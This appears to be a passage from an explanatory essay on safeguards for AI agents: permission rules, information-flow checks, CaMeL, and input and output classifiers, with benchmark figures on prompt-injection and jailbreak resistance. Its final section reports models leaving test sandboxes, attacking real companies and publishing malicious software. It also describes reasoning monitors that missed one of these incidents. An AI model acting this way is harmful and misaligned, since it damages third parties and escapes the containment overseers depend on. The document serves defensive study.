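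The rule applies equally whether the model misunderstood the request, made an ordinary error or followed an injected instruction. Its weak point is the function `is_to_family_member`, which serves as a basic concept in an ontology. If the function compares only first names, it will accept the wrong Bob. Confirmation also has limits as a recovery action. Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that people who get too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading them.

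Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. Their categories add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run a program, and the rules flagged 333 of these (79%). The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. In two categories, which together had 58 programs, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of programs, which is probably the source of the paper's claim of "over 90%".

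In a second test, a household robot without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, but with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54% with the rules. The checks took less than three milliseconds, while an average run of the programming agent took 25 seconds. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested, so the results don't show how the rules would handle a risk nobody had listed.

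OpenAI's o1, a much older model than today's best, also wrote rules. One banned pouring any liquid, even to water a houseplant. Another protected only the sensitive files named in its examples.

### Typed tools, histories and ontologies

A rule can be no more precise than the description of the action it checks. A payment tool with *typed* arguments has separate fields for the recipient and the amount, so a rule can refer to either. A shell, the text interface through which programmers operate a computer, takes any command as a string of characters. *Tether* (2026) has a rule against uploading copies of a particular file. This rule can be expressed exactly with typed tools for copying and writing, but only approximated with a shell.

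*INFUSE* (2026) adapted two rule-based defences to agents that use a shell and tested them with five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the rate of successful attacks was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without a defence. One of the defences also cut the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with task-completion data. These results apply to the adaptations, not to every version of the two defences.

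Many actions are harmful only because of what came before them. An email to an outsider may be fine unless the agent has just opened a confidential file. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore record which messages and files could have influenced each action. Their system, FORGE, uses rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. In ordinary notation, one rule is

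$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a) \Rightarrow \text{Deny}(a)$$

One rule blocks a message to an outsider if both untrusted content and secret data may have influenced the message. Other rules track both kinds of influence by passing labels from each event to everything that depends on it.

Datalog follows the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact the program cannot derive as false. This is cautious for a rule that requires approval, because the program refuses the action if it finds no record of approval. But it is risky for the rule above, because the message counts as untainted and goes out if the software fails to record that a document came from outside. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. The rules must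 also express what the user wants.

In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, leaked data in all five trials despite an instruction not to, but leaked nothing with FORGE. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%, although a stricter system that tracks information flow completed only 33.2%.

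Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, use an ontology, with a T-Box for general knowledge about actions and an A-Box for verified facts about the current task. The T-Box records which states an action requires, establishes, ends or reveals. For a proposed action x, the program calculates the missing requirements

$$M = \text{Req}(x) \setminus \text{State}$$

where Req(x) is the set of states the action requires, State is the set of verified states, and the backslash removes the second set from the first. An action outside the user's authorisation is *forbidden*. Otherwise it is *ready* if M is empty and *waiting* if it is not. A waiting action resembles the answer "unknown" from an open-world reasoner, and the agent may try to establish the missing fact by an authorised route.

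A language model proposes new axioms from training runs, but the system adopts them only after checking them for consistency and testing them on separate data. It then freezes the T-Box. New axioms can't widen the agent's authority. Xiong and colleagues report no successful attacks on three benchmarks, including two not used to train the ontology. This result covers only the attacks in those benchmarks.

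Other designs address who supplies the rules and facts. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the data's owner sets the maximum permission, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow it. If the owner sets the maximum too high, the program still enforces it. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. These checks rely on tool results and the user's messages, but never on the model's own claims.

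### CaMeL and the separation of data from instructions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, limits how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a plumber's invoice in the mailbox and pay it. Following the accounts in Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the process would be:

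1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, processes the email and returns the amount and account number.
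4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before the payment, a policy checks these labels. It might require that the account number come from the user's address book.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward private files, the privileged model never receives it, so the program has no step that forwards them. If the program contains a conditional, untrusted data can still determine which branch runs. It can also supply a false amount, which is why the labels and policies are necessary.

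The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter and policies are correct. It doesn't ensure that what the agent tells its user is true. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary can repeat a misleading instruction from a document, and a person may then follow it.

The first assumption can fail when agents give each other tasks. One agent may include text from a database in its request to another, which treats the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can then be insecure even if CaMeL protects each one. They fixed this by sending data through a separate channel that the second agent's privileged model can't access. Each of their five models faced 949 cases with an injected instruction:

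| Model | Attacks succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL for each agent | With the separate channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the measured benefit for them is small. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced their success rate by an average of 13.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 21.6 points across all five models. The separate channel reduced the two strongest models' success rate by less than one additional point. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends mostly on attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large-scale testing has found successful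 attacks on every frontier model examined.

They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, which can stop it from completing tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues turned the policies on and ran 97 tasks with no attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed about half of the tasks and blocked about a quarter. Most of the others failed because the model wrote an incorrect program, which a stronger model would probably do less often.

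CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "an agent must close every incident ticket it opens." CaMeLoT translates the agent's program into a state machine before anything runs and checks such rules on every possible path. In a security-office example, it caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows a difference in which rules the two systems can express but doesn't measure how often either would help.

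### Classifiers for inputs and outputs

A model can cause some harm without using any tool, for example by explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Permissions on files or accounts don't prevent this, and a list of forbidden words would block much legitimate chemistry. To prevent such harm, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generates artificial examples from a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content and trains classifiers on them, so that a learned model applies explicit rules.

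The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened the user's input and the model's output separately. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased computation by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the design in three ways. One classifier now assesses the output together with the input, since a sentence can be harmless alone and harmful as the answer to a particular question. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, the cheap classifier is a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal values. It is thus a model monitor, and costs almost nothing because the model has already calculated those values. For suspicious exchanges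 the system combines both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts share fewer errors than two ordinary classifiers do. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get dangerous information, the best probe alone let roughly 1.4% succeed.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to look for weaknesses. They counted a weakness as serious if a single approach got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

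| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

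The savings are very large, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and if the weaknesses occurred independently, the chance of finding one or none would be 12%. No tester found an approach that worked on all eight questions against the newest system. Testers in the paid programme also found none against the small-then-larger system, but experts outside the programme later found some with considerable effort.

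A refusal rate of 0.05% means one exchange in 2,000. Because real attempts are rare, most of these refusals may well be false alarms, but they inconvenience users much less than the runway monitors did, which rejected up to two images in five.

### Forbidden actions and harmful permitted ones

Suppose an agent has permission to delete files in a project folder. A user asks it to free some space, and it deletes the only copy of last year's results. The permission rule allows this because the file is in that folder. A classifier that checks the request and the file names might detect the mistake, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

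| Failure | Permission rule | CaMeL | Learned classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden action | Blocks it, if every route to the action passes the check | Blocks it, if a policy forbids it | May recognise it |
| Injected instruction | Limits the damage to permitted actions | Keeps it from adding steps to the program | May recognise the text |
| False data in a document | Misses it, if the resulting action is permitted | Can keep it out of sensitive arguments, but not out of a summary | May recognise it, if it is implausible |
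| Permitted action that is harmful in context | Misses it | Misses it | May recognise it |
| Harmful answer without a tool call | Misses it | Misses it | May recognise it |

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL and learned detectors on the same newly generated attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of the tasks. Two learned detectors, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, reduced it to 7.5% each, but one completed 40% of the tasks and the other 90%. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, one attack got past CaMeL and three got past each detector, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between 27.5% and 90% of tasks completed is too large to be due to chance.

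### Test environments that were connected to the internet

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

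One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed anything.

"No internet access" was a design assumption that nobody checked during the exercises, like an approach cone that nobody checks in flight. Testing every possible connection beforehand or watching the logs during the exercises could have exposed the fault. Blocking the connection would have prevented access without relying on the model to recognise anything.

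The prompt also gave the models a false description of their environment. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised this view in September, after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make Mythos 5's environment look more real, it kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The model that attacked the company with the matching name had recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

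Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks for these tests, and later checked which monitors would have helped with the three incidents from July. The classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in one mode of its programming tool would have blocked two. One set of monitors, which examines a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. These monitors failed for the same reason as the model, because they treated its repeated statement that the environment was simulated as true. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often any of these monitors would catch such behavior.

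Isolation can also fail when it is enforced. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Testing for open connections might not have revealed that flaw. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the connection was permitted, preventing the harm would have required narrower permissions, a monitor that recognised the actions as harmful, or a model that did not attempt them.
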